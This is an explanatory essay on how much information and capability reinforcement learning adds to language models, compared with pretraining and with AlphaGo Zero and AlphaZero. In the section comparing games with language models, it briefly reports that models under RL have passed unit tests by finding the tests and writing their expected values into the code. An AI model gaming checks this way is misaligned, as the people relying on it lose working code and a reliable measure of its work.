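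Ord checks his figure against the size of GPT-4. He estimates that the model has about 10¹² parameters, which he counts as 3 × 10¹³ bits, and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens, so it has room for 3 bits per token. But this assumes that a parameter stores about 30 bits, and measured capacity is far lower. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that they could memorise at most about 3.6 bits of random data per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 has room for 0.36 bits per token, about an eighth of Ord's estimate.

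The correction is larger for the invented model, which has fewer parameters for the same amount of text. Its 100 billion parameters could hold 3.6 × 10¹¹ bits, or 0.036 bits for each of its 10 trillion training tokens. Dividing the total bits by the pretraining compute gives 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits per FLOP. That is 480 times the ceiling for RL, down from 40,000 times before the correction.

This ratio is still large, and it could be higher if RL also stores less than it receives, as the 13-parameter result suggests. It is also extrapolated from models of at most 1.5 billion parameters to one of 100 billion. Counting what the model can keep has reduced the ratio by a factor of about 80. Ord warns that his numbers are upper limits, and that a higher limit doesn't guarantee more learning.

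### Feedback with more than one bit

RL can use more detailed rewards than a single pass/fail at the end of a rollout. A program can give partial credit for a partly correct answer, or check each step and reward it separately. With a yes-or-no check at every token, the maximum information from the reward rises from 1 bit per rollout to 1 bit per token. Ord doubts how much these richer rewards help. A 32-bit score could carry 32 bits in theory, but he isn't sure a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

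Distillation is the usual way to get feedback on every token. *SRPO* (2026) uses the same model as student and teacher, but the teacher also sees a written reflection. The paper reports that distillation methods of this kind match RL from final rewards in 10 to 100 times fewer gradient steps. Feedback on every token of a 10,000-token answer raises the ceiling on information about 10,000-fold, so most of the additional bits evidently didn't speed up learning. The reported saving also counts only gradient steps and leaves out the compute used by the teacher's passes.

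Written criticism can also carry more information than a score. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) trains a model to write prompts for another model and shows it critiques of its earlier failures. With the critiques, training converged in fewer than half as many steps. The paper assumes that the information in the critiques caused the speedup, but doesn't measure that information.

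Failed attempts also differ in ways the reward doesn't record, since one may go wrong on the first line and another on the last. *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) used a judge model to grade wrong solutions to mathematics problems by their steps. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on these graded failures did better on all four benchmarks than one trained only on correct solutions. But the judge adds its own knowledge, so this result doesn't show how much a model could learn from failures alone.

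### Bits about the task

Defenders of RL reply that although it provides far fewer bits than pretraining, all of them concern success at the task. Most of the bits from pretraining have little to do with any particular task, and the useful ones can be hard to separate from the rest.

The same point applies to worked solutions. Suppose a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, and someone gives it a correct 10,000-token solution. By Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token, the text contains 30,000 bits. But if the solution is a random one of the successes the model could have produced itself, it shows only that this attempt belongs to the successful 1%, which is 6.6 bits of information regardless of the solution's length. The other bits record which success it was, including its wording and layout.

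Morris and colleagues offer a hypothesis in these terms for why supervised fine-tuning needed so many more parameters than RL in their experiments. Nothing in a demonstration marks which of its features matter, so the model has to store them all. In RL, a habit that helps is reinforced repeatedly, while a habit that appears equally often in passing and failing attempts gets no consistent push in either direction. The hypothesis fits their result that supervised training of 120 parameters reached only 84% on GSM8K, one point more than with 13.

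The speed of RL is weaker support for the argument, because fast improvement may reflect the model's existing abilities more than how well the reward targets the skill being trained. Developers sometimes see clear gains within ten RL steps, which pretraining could never achieve from scratch, but RL starts with a strong model. Supervised training of a strong model can also be quick. The fine-tuning on 29 worked examples described earlier brought a large gain, though only in the largest model tested.

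The information argument is right for plain facts. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post, tests it with 60 small training runs in which a model had to memorise a random number between 1 and N. A model that is shown the number should need about the same number of examples for any N, while one that is told only whether its guess is right should need a number of guesses proportional to N. The author reports that the results agree with the theory. For the random 20-digit number in the earlier example, supervised training took 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Pass/fail RL would need around 10²⁰ guesses. At 50 tokens per guess, that is 4 × 10³³ FLOP, hundreds of millions of times the compute of pretraining.

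Useful skills can also fall on this side. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) built 1,877 artificial exercises in diagnosing failed AI training runs. After supervised training on 1,200 correct solutions, a model scored 0.785 on the hard exercises. Fifteen steps of GRPO on the base model raised the score from 0.311 to 0.314. Fifteen steps is very little training, and the comparison doesn't control for compute, so it can't show that RL would have failed with longer training.

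After 60 GRPO steps, the fine-tuned model's score had risen by 0.22 percentage points, which is within the range of chance, and by 0.33 points on exercises of a different kind. Most of the remaining errors were the same in every attempt, which probably left GRPO with little to learn from.

### Training only on successful attempts

An apparently simple test of whether dense feedback helps is to fine-tune a model on its own passing attempts at problems, using the ordinary loss at every token. If bits per token determined which method works better, this should easily beat RL. Some defenders of RL say it does worse in practice and conclude that the objective matters more than the number of bits.

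Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) made the comparison in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, with four attempts at each mathematics problem. RAFT is the simple method just described. RAFT++ adds corrections for how far the model has changed since it wrote the attempts. Reinforce, PPO and GRPO are RL methods that also use failed attempts. The scores are average percentages over three benchmarks.

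| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

GRPO scores only 0.2 and 0.8 points higher than RAFT++, so training only on successes isn't clearly worse here. RAFT++ improved faster at first, but GRPO later overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a rapid loss of variety in the RAFT models' answers, which left them with less to explore.

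The near-tie doesn't support the bits-per-token argument either. The model generated every token in these attempts, so the only new information is which attempts passed. RAFT and RL receive the same rewards, and RAFT leaves part of the information in the failures unused. Their updates are also almost the same. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the basic RL update raises the probability of the passing attempts and does nothing with the rest, just as fine-tuning on fresh successes does.

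Failures can even make the model worse. The basic Reinforce method gives each failed attempt a reward of −1, so when all four attempts at a problem fail, the update pushes the model away from those answers without providing a better one. If the problem is very hard, these failures carry almost no information, but they could still cause a large update. Xiong and colleagues found that dropping problems where every attempt failed explained most of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce.

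### Why a few bits can be enough

Elicitation needs very little information. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p, and training restricts it to the solutions it already produces. Each successful answer y then becomes 1/p times as likely as before:

q(y) = p₀(y) / p

The KL divergence between the restricted model and the original is therefore log₂(1/p) bits, or 6.6 bits at a success rate of 1%. Rewards supply slightly more than this, about 8 bits, because a success takes 100 attempts on average and the reward for each attempt carries 0.081 bits.

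The table extends this to other success rates, using 10,000-token rollouts by the invented model and training on all of them.

| Success rate | Bits needed | Average attempts per success | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1% | 6.6 | 100 | 8 × 10¹⁷ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 | 10,000 | 8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1 in a billion | 29.9 | 1 billion | 8 × 10²⁴ |

Between the second row and the last, the information needed grows less than fivefold while the compute grows ten-million-fold. A rare solution takes only a few more bits than a common one, but each bit takes far more compute to find, and the last row requires more compute than the model's entire pretraining. The compute needed to find a success therefore limits RL more than the number of bits does.

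The number of bits per FLOP in RL varies with the model's success rate, which depends on what the model has already learned.

The total information a training run must supply depends on how much the problems have in common. If each of 10,000 problems with a 1% success rate needed its own adjustment, the run would have to supply 66,000 bits. A change that helps with all of them, such as writing out longer reasoning, could take far fewer. Morris and colleagues suggest that something like this happened when they trained only 13 parameters. They also found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of their best performance, which makes sense if larger models have more knowledge that a small change can bring into use.

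A small change to a model can also improve its accuracy on new problems. *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Bridgewater AIA Labs, 2026) compressed what a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had learned from RL into a few kilobytes, or tens of thousands of bits. That is too small to store the answers to hundreds of thousands of training problems, so the paper could prove a minimum accuracy on new problems of the same kind. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, this minimum was 9 to 51% above the base model's accuracy.

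Pass/fail rewards alone were not enough to reach that size. The researchers first ran RL with no limit on the number of trained parameters, then distilled the result into the small version using feedback on every token. Running RL directly on the small version lowered the guarantee by about 15% on average. A few kilobytes were enough to store the improvement, but sparse rewards were a poor way to learn what those kilobytes should contain.

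## Game-playing systems that passed human strength

The strongest evidence that RL can create a capability comes from AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two game-playing programs from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Nearly all the language models in the RL experiments described so far had first trained on large amounts of human text, so elicitation could explain their gains. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero started with random parameters, which left nothing to elicit, and they trained on no human games. Both became stronger than a program that had beaten one of the world's best players.

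### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board and compete for territory. According to Google DeepMind (2017), the versions of AlphaGo before AlphaGo Zero began by training on thousands of games between human amateurs and professionals. One of them beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and learned by playing against copies of itself (self-play).

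Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single neural network with two outputs. For any position, it computes a probability for each possible move and a value, which is a prediction of who will win. With random parameters, both outputs are worthless at first. Training repeats four steps:

1. Before each move, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, using the network to decide which continuations to examine and how good they look.
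2. It chooses its move from the results of the search, and plays on in this way until the game ends.
3. The rules determine the winner.
4. The training program adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search results and its value comes closer to the actual outcome. The new network then guides the next searches.

Each simulation starts from the current position and follows the move with the highest score:

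score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and Q is the average value of the positions it led to. The constant c sets how much the search explores. Early on, the search mostly tries moves with a high P. As visits accumulate, it runs most of its simulations on moves with a high Q.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 40% and move B only 5%, but A loses a group of stones a few turns later. The search reveals this and spends 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on B. The training target for B is then its share of the simulations, 75%, and the update moves the network's 5% towards that target. Next time, the network will give moves like B a higher probability before any search.

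The function that training minimises is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π × ln p + a small penalty on large parameters

Here z is the result of the game (+1 or −1), v is the predicted value, and π and p are the probabilities that the search and the network assign to each move. The second term has the same form as the loss in language-model pretraining, except that the target comes from the program's own search instead of human text. The network learns to imitate its own play with search, which is stronger than its play without search.

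Two precautions kept the training loop from stalling. The program added random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, so it sometimes tried moves the network had given low probabilities. After every 1,000 updates, the new network played 400 games against the best network so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them.

### Three days, forty days and what they cost

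Silver and colleagues ran the procedure twice, first for three days with a network of 20 residual blocks (groups of layers), then for about 40 days with 40 blocks. Ratings are on the Elo scale, where a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games.

| Time | Run | What AlphaGo Zero could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both | Random moves |
| 3 hours | Three-day | Greedy captures, much like a human beginner |
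| 19 hours | Three-day | Basic life-and-death, influence and territory |
| Within 24 hours | Three-day | Beat a network with the same design that had trained on human games |
| 36 hours | Three-day | Passed AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol |
| 72 hours | Three-day | Beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 |
| 40 days | Forty-day | Rating of 5,185, against 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee |

After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program with the same learning algorithm that was first trained on human games and used some hand-designed features. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games.

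The AlphaGo Zero paper doesn't give the number of machines used for self-play, but the blog post *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates it from the length of the run. Playing 4.9 million games in 72 hours, at an average of 211 moves per game and 0.4 seconds per move, would take 1,595 machines. With four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) per machine, that makes 6,380 TPUs, which would have cost about $3 million to rent in 2018.

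The size of the network gives another estimate of the training compute. A 20-block network applies about 24 million parameters at each of the board's 361 points, which takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per position. The three-day run evaluated about 1.7 × 10¹² positions (games × moves per game × simulations per move), so it used about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP. The longer run played six times as many games with a network twice as deep, and used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

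OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times the compute of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. That comes to 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is somewhat lower than the previous estimate but compatible with it, since OpenAI aims only to be right within a factor of 2 or 3.

Almost none of this compute went into updating the network. In the three-day run, the updates covered 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions. Even if each position in an update takes three times as much compute as an evaluation, because of the backward pass, self-play took about 385 times as much compute as the updates. Leaving out self-play would therefore understate AlphaGo Zero's compute nearly 400-fold. By comparison, generating rollouts takes only a quarter of the RL compute for a language model that trains on all of them.

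The network trained on human games used no self-play. If it had a similar number of updates, its training took roughly a hundredth of the compute that AlphaGo Zero needed to overtake it, assuming that happened near the end of the first day. Two networks with the same design can therefore reach the same playing strength with very different amounts of compute, depending on whether they learn from good moves that others have already found.

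### One algorithm for three games

AlphaZero applied nearly the same procedure to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). It dropped the parts that depended on Go, such as training on rotated and reflected boards. It also dropped the 55% test and instead updated one network continually. Each game got its own network, starting from random parameters, and each search used 800 simulations.

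| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Time to pass an earlier program | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | 60 wins, 40 losses against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

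AlphaZero trained on chess for nine hours, using 5,000 TPUs for self-play and 64 newer ones to update the network. Self-play alone took 45,000 TPU-hours, or about five years on one chip, so times like "four hours" can give the wrong impression of how quickly AlphaZero learned.

Stockfish was the reigning computer chess champion, but critics disputed the conditions of its match against AlphaZero. Both programs had a fixed one minute per move, and Stockfish had 64 processor threads but only 1 GB of memory for storing positions. In the 2018 journal version of the paper, DeepMind reported a 1,000-game match under conditions closer to tournament play. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

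AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, and Stockfish examined about 70 million. This difference suggests that AlphaZero's network had learned to judge positions and moves well enough to make most of Stockfish's search unnecessary. It doesn't show how much compute each system used, because each AlphaZero evaluation took far more arithmetic.

### What the networks learned

In its first three days of training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered five joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals learn, and it later came to prefer previously unknown variations. It learned ladders late in training, although these long capturing sequences are among the first things human beginners learn.

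AlphaZero found the 12 most common human chess openings by itself and played them often. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked inside the network for human concepts that conventional chess programs can compute, from whether there is a passed pawn to a full evaluation of the position. For each concept, they trained a linear probe, a weighted sum used to predict the concept's value from the network's internal activity. They repeated this at every block of the network and at many points in its training.

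The probes predicted many concepts more accurately from the network's internal activity than from the raw board, so the network must have computed something related to them. Many of these concepts appeared at about the same time, early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was changing rapidly. At first, material (the pieces each side has) was the main predictor of the network's evaluation of a position. King safety and mobility became important much later. The concepts developed in a very similar way in a second training run.

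These results show correlation, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't establish causes. A probe can find a concept in the network even if the network never uses it to choose a move. The probes' predictions were also incomplete, so the network's version of a concept may differ from the human one. Still, the network had no human examples to copy, so the game must lead a strong player to something like these concepts.

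In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues studied the opposite question, whether AlphaZero had learned concepts that people did not have. They searched its internal activity for directions that might correspond to new concepts. They kept a candidate only if it was teachable, meaning that another AI agent could learn it from examples, and novel, meaning that it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones in a mathematical comparison of the two sets.

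The researchers then gave four leading grandmasters chess positions that illustrated the concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves and part of the search behind them. All four improved at finding AlphaZero's moves in positions of this kind. However, the study had only four players, and practice on such unusual positions could explain some of the improvement. The method also finds only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the network's activity, while a plan in chess may combine several. But if even part of the improvement came from learning the concepts, RL produced chess knowledge that some of the best human players lacked and could learn.

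### Whether strength follows compute

Within a single training method, playing strength rises predictably with compute. In 2021, Andy Jones trained many AlphaZero-style players for Hex, a game in which each side tries to connect two opposite edges of a board. He used boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, small enough that he could vary both the compute and the difficulty of the game. Until players approached perfect play, a player trained with twice as much compute as its opponent won roughly two thirds of their games.

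Jones compared this with a toy game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two thirds of the time. The match may be a coincidence, but the toy game shows that ratings can rise steadily without steady progress in understanding.

He also measured how far training can replace search during play. With each tenfold increase in training compute, the program needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well, down to the point where it hardly searched at all. At that rate, cutting the search a thousandfold would take about 360 times the training compute. The extra training is worthwhile only if the program will play a great many games. The rate might be quite different for Go or chess.

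Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros found similar regularities in Connect Four and Pentago, where playing strength followed power laws in network size and compute, with nearly the same exponents in both games. The fitted power laws implied that well-known game-playing systems had used networks much too small for their compute. In later work, they found that larger networks played worse in some games. In these games, final positions recur unusually often, and the larger networks appeared to concentrate on them at the expense of the more important early positions.

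When game-playing systems differ in design or training method, training compute no longer tracks playing strength, as is also true of language models. AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months, although AlphaGo Zero may have used more chips. Silver and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training four network designs on the same fixed set of self-play games. Replacing the older type of layer with residual blocks added over 600 Elo points, and predicting moves and outcomes with one network instead of two added around 600 more. The designs differed somewhat in compute per position.

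### The argument from games to new knowledge

The case for treating these systems as proof that RL compute adds knowledge has four steps:

1. The networks started from random parameters and trained on no human examples.
2. The finished systems play better than any person.
3. What puts them ahead of people therefore came from RL.
4. So RL compute put new knowledge into the network.

Step 1 holds, with some qualifications. People supplied the rules, the shape of the board and, for AlphaGo Zero, the fact that rotating the board doesn't change the game. They also borrowed the network design from image recognition and tuned the search settings, but none of this included information about which moves are good.

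Under the budget definition, this gain counts as creation. If one legal move in ten were good enough to keep a random player in the game against a professional, the player's chance of lasting 105 turns would be about 10⁻¹⁰⁵. No feasible number of attempts would make the gain count as elicitation, whereas 100,000 attempts were enough for Gemma in Qu's experiment.

Step 2 is true of the network combined with search. Without search, the network from the 40-day run was rated 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015, and well below AlphaGo Lee. With five seconds of search per move, it was rated 5,185. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the network with search.

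So much of the superhuman play comes from search. But search is useless without a trained network, since AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move even when its moves were random. Training improved the network's judgement of positions, which made each simulation more useful. This weakens step 4 without refuting it. RL did put a great deal of knowledge into the network, but the system needs both that knowledge and fresh computation at every move to beat people.

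The rules of Go determine perfect play, so a program with unlimited compute could find it by exhaustive search, without training. That search is infeasible in practice, and training replaces part of it with a network that recognises good moves. The knowledge the network gains was always implicit in the rules, but it is sometimes new to people as well.

Even if all four steps hold, they show only that RL can create capability, not that the amount of compute measures the amount of capability. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis by Alex Lyzhov in which GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero. That ratio doesn't describe the difference in what they learned to do. GPT-3 could translate, summarise and answer questions on thousands of subjects, while AlphaGo Zero could only play one board game, though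 it did so far better than GPT-3 did any of its tasks.

### More feedback than a win or a loss

RL worked so well on board games partly because search gives the network a target to learn from at every move. The notes to *Eric Jang*, a podcast episode about building AlphaGo from scratch, point out that this avoids the credit assignment problem, which is working out which moves in a long game deserve credit for the result. The notes describe the search's suggestion as strictly better than the network's own choice, but Silver and colleagues claim only that it is usually much stronger.

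A search target can also carry far more detail than a result. Go has 362 possible moves, counting a pass, so naming one takes up to 8.5 bits. Over 211 moves that is up to about 1,800 bits per game, while the result carries at most one. (The rules and the network fully determine the search apart from its random noise, so in Shannon's sense these bits are hardly new information at all.)

But producing this detail takes a lot of compute. Each target requires 1,600 evaluations, so it provides at most 0.005 bits per evaluation. That limit is about 50 times the ceiling of 0.0001 bits per token for pass/fail rewards in the earlier language-model example. If AlphaGo Zero had learned only from wins and losses, its feedback would have been over 30 times sparser than the language model's.

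Self-play also keeps opponents evenly matched, so a program wins about half its games at every stage, and results are most informative at that success rate. Even two random players produce a winner, so AlphaGo Zero always had a result to learn from, unlike the models in Qu's experiment that never earned a reward.

The third advantage is an exact simulator. The program can compute the position that any move will lead to and score a finished game with certainty. It can try different lines of play inside the search, and the results will hold in the real game. A company testing a business plan or a biologist planning an experiment has no such simulator.

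### Opponents that self-play never produced

DeepMind inferred AlphaGo Zero's superiority over people mostly from its results against other programs that had beaten them. This inference assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A will beat C. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail badly. They trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo, a strong open-source Go program that also learns by self-play. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

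Human amateurs could beat the adversary, but it beat KataGo by getting the program to form a ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo seemed to rate such a group as safe until it could no longer be saved. The method also worked against other strong Go programs, and a skilled human player could learn it and win without a computer's help.

In 2024, some of the same researchers tested three defences, including a different type of network and further training against the attack. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new adversary trained against it.

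KataGo still beats professionals who play normally, and it learned to do so through self-play, so the attack doesn't undo the evidence that training created its skill. But the attack does undermine the idea that this skill amounts to a general understanding of Go. Self-play teaches a network about positions that arise between strong copies of itself. Millions of games had evidently not taught KataGo to handle the ring, which a person can understand after a short explanation. Using more compute for the same kind of games may not fix this, because the games may never contain the right positions.

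The skill doesn't carry over to other games either. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. AlphaZero's chess network could not take a Go board as input. It expected an 8 × 8 board and chose among 4,672 encoded moves, while the Go network used a 19 × 19 board and 362 moves. The lack of transfer is therefore partly built into the design, and we can't tell from it whether RL on games could produce general skills in a more flexible network. DeepMind had to spend compute training a separate network for each game, and the general part of AlphaZero was the training algorithm that people had written.

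### What carries over to language models

In *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (2025), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Sholto Douglas, who works on RL at Anthropic, about the finding by Yue and colleagues that base models catch up with RL-trained ones when they get enough attempts. Douglas defended RL for language models, replying that the models in that study had probably been trained with little RL compute compared with their pretraining. He called training compute a "decent proxy" for the new knowledge or capability that training adds, and cited DeepMind's Go and chess systems as proof that RL can teach a network more than people know if the reward is clean enough.

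The game results in Douglas's answer show that nothing inherent in RL prevents it from creating capability, so a negative result from a small RL run can't establish a general limit. But they don't support using compute as a proxy for capability gained, because AlphaGo Zero's compute depended heavily on its having to find good moves by itself. A network trained on human games reached a similar level with perhaps a hundredth of the compute. Douglas himself added that success also takes the right algorithm.

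Low RL compute also can't fully explain the difference between games and language. Epoch AI estimates that the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1 used 6 × 10²³ FLOP, two to four times the estimates for AlphaGo Zero. Even the lower share that Wolfe quotes for R1-Zero would imply about 10²³ FLOP of RL, close to AlphaGo Zero's total. R1 spread its compute over many kinds of problem and used a much larger network, so each FLOP contributed less to any single skill. Its rewards were also far less detailed than AlphaGo Zero's search targets.

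RL on language models shares some of the features that made the games work:

| Feature | AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | RL on language models with checkable rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random parameters | A network trained on human text |
| First rewards | Every decisive game has a winner | The model must sometimes succeed |
| Level of difficulty | Self-play adjusts it automatically | Developers must choose suitable problems |
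| Feedback within an attempt | A search target at every move | Usually none |
| Check on the result | The rules decide exactly | Exact for some mathematics, less reliable for code and weak for essays |
| Range of tasks | One game per network | Many tasks in one network |

Even in programming, the check on results is weaker for language models than for Go systems. Winning is the goal in Go, whereas passing a unit test is only evidence that a program works. Douglas described models that earn the reward by finding the test and writing its expected values into their code. In such cases, RL compute can create a capability for passing tests that has no practical use.

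Language models have a better starting point for reinforcement learning than game-playing systems such as AlphaZero did. Douglas recalled that the learning curves in RL papers from around 2017 stayed flat for a long time, while the system learned the basics, and then rose steeply. Pretraining lets language models skip most of the flat part. In his account, AlphaZero had no comparable starting point for real-world tasks, however good it became at chess.

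Patel wondered how much of AlphaGo's compute had gone into reaching a merely reasonable level. AlphaGo Zero's published results allow a rough answer. It overtook the network trained on human games within the first day of its three-day run, so it needed at most a third of that run's compute. That is about 3% of the compute for the 40-day run, though a larger network might have needed more. On these figures, most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into improving beyond the level of a player that had learned from human games. A language model's RL stage starts from a model trained on human writing, so most of that stage's compute could in principle also go into improving beyond what the model learned from people, if the rewards were good enough to guide the improvement.

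## Knowledge produced by computation alone

AlphaZero began with the rules of chess, a training program and some random numbers, and ended with a network that holds a great deal of knowledge about the game. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this is odd. The rules fit into a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm is also short, but the network has tens of millions of parameters. Two well-established theorems seem to imply that training added almost no information.

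### Two theorems about information

The data processing inequality comes from Shannon's information theory. Let W be something a person wants to know about, X some data on it, and Y the result of processing X without looking at W again. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

Here I(X; W) is the mutual information, the number of bits that X reveals about W on average. Sharpening a blurred photograph can make a face easier to recognise, but it can't add evidence about the face that the photograph lacked. A related result says that a deterministic calculation f cannot increase entropy, the average number of bits needed to record an outcome:

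H(f(X)) ≤ H(X)

If a 64-bit seed fixes every random choice in AlphaZero's training and the hardware adds no randomness, the finished network has at most 64 bits of entropy.

Shannon's theory applies to random quantities. Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single object, such as one particular file. The complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and stops. The first billion digits of π have a very low complexity, because a short program can calculate them. (The choice of programming language changes K by at most a constant.) For a calculation f,

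K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a constant. Suppose the rules, the seed and the training program take up 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits. A network with 24 million 16-bit parameters takes up 384 million bits, but its Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 800,000, because anyone with the program and enough compute could train the network again.

The same reasoning makes mathematics seem to contain almost no information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, a blog post about the paper, gives the example of all theorems that the proof-checking program Lean accepts. A short program can list them by trying every possible string and keeping those that pass.

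### An observer with limited compute

Both theorems are correct, but they allow the observer unlimited computation. Someone with unlimited time could work out perfect play from the rules of chess alone. Finzi and colleagues propose measuring information for an observer with only a fixed amount of compute.

Finzi and colleagues' simplest example is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string. If a 256-bit seed produces a million bits, the string's entropy is still 256 bits. But a good generator's output looks like a million coin tosses to anyone who lacks the seed and can't try all 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. They prove that, for observers limited to polynomial time, running the generator increases the apparent information from about the length of the seed to about the length of the output. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, as most cryptographers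 believe.

The extra information in that example is useless noise, so a measure of knowledge has to separate structure from randomness. Finzi and colleagues do this with a two-part description of a dataset X. The first part is a program P that assigns probabilities to possible datasets, and the second records which dataset actually occurred, given those probabilities. Only programs that run within a time limit T are allowed. The best one is

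P* = the program that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over possible datasets. The two parts of this shortest description define two quantities:

- Epiplexity, S_T(X) = |P*|, is the structure the observer can extract.
- Time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is what remains unpredictable to that observer.

Suppose a 1,000-bit program that models only letter frequencies leaves 4 million bits of a text to record. A 300,000-bit program that also models words and grammar leaves 3 million, for a shorter total of 3.3 million. A third program, 600,000 bits long, models the plot as well and leaves 2.5 million, for a total of 3.1 million, but it runs more slowly. An observer with enough compute to run the third program finds 600,000 bits of structure in the text, while one with only enough to run the second finds 300,000.

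Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a tiny program can assign equal probability to every sequence. A repeating pattern has little of either. For Lean's theorems, an observer who can't search every string probably needs a longer program that stores common proof patterns, so epiplexity can be high even when Kolmogorov complexity is low.

### Reading structure from a loss curve

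Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. To measure a network's description length, they describe the training run that produced it, using a method called prequential coding. The size of the network's parameter file would overstate the length.

A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits each training token in log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the current network gave it, and both then train on that token. At the end, the receiver has the data and an identical trained network. The total number of bits is the area under the loss curve. Subtracting the bits that the data would take with the finished network leaves an estimate for the network alone:

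|P| ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)]

Zᵢ is a training token, Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on that token, and P_M is the finished network. The result is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. The table shows this calculation for three invented runs of 100 million tokens, with losses in bits per token.

| Data | Average loss, first 1 million tokens | Next 9 million | Last 90 million | Final loss | Area above final loss |
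|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating pattern | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 million bits |
| Text | 6.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 41.5 million bits |
| Random characters | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 |

For the text, the area is 2.8 × 1 + 1.3 × 9 + 0.3 × 90 = 41.5 million bits. About two thirds comes from the last 90 million tokens, although the loss falls much faster at the start. Describing another 100 million tokens of the same text would take 320 million bits, all of which counts as time-bounded entropy. A full estimate repeats the calculation for many network sizes and training lengths and takes the shortest two-part description within the compute limit.

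Donoway and colleagues' excess description length is almost the same area, measured during fine-tuning. For the invented model, with the constants from Hoffmann's scaling law, the area above the final loss in pretraining is about 4.7 × 10¹¹ bits, or 0.047 bits per token. This is much lower than Toby Ord's 3 bits per token, but close to the 0.036 bits per token from the memorisation estimate, which used a quite different method.

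Finzi and colleagues identify two gaps in the loss-curve estimate. It subtracts one upper bound from another, and the result need not be an upper bound. The argument shows that a program of about this length exists, but not that it runs within the time limit. The estimate also depends on the type of network and training algorithm they used, and a better learner might find a shorter description.

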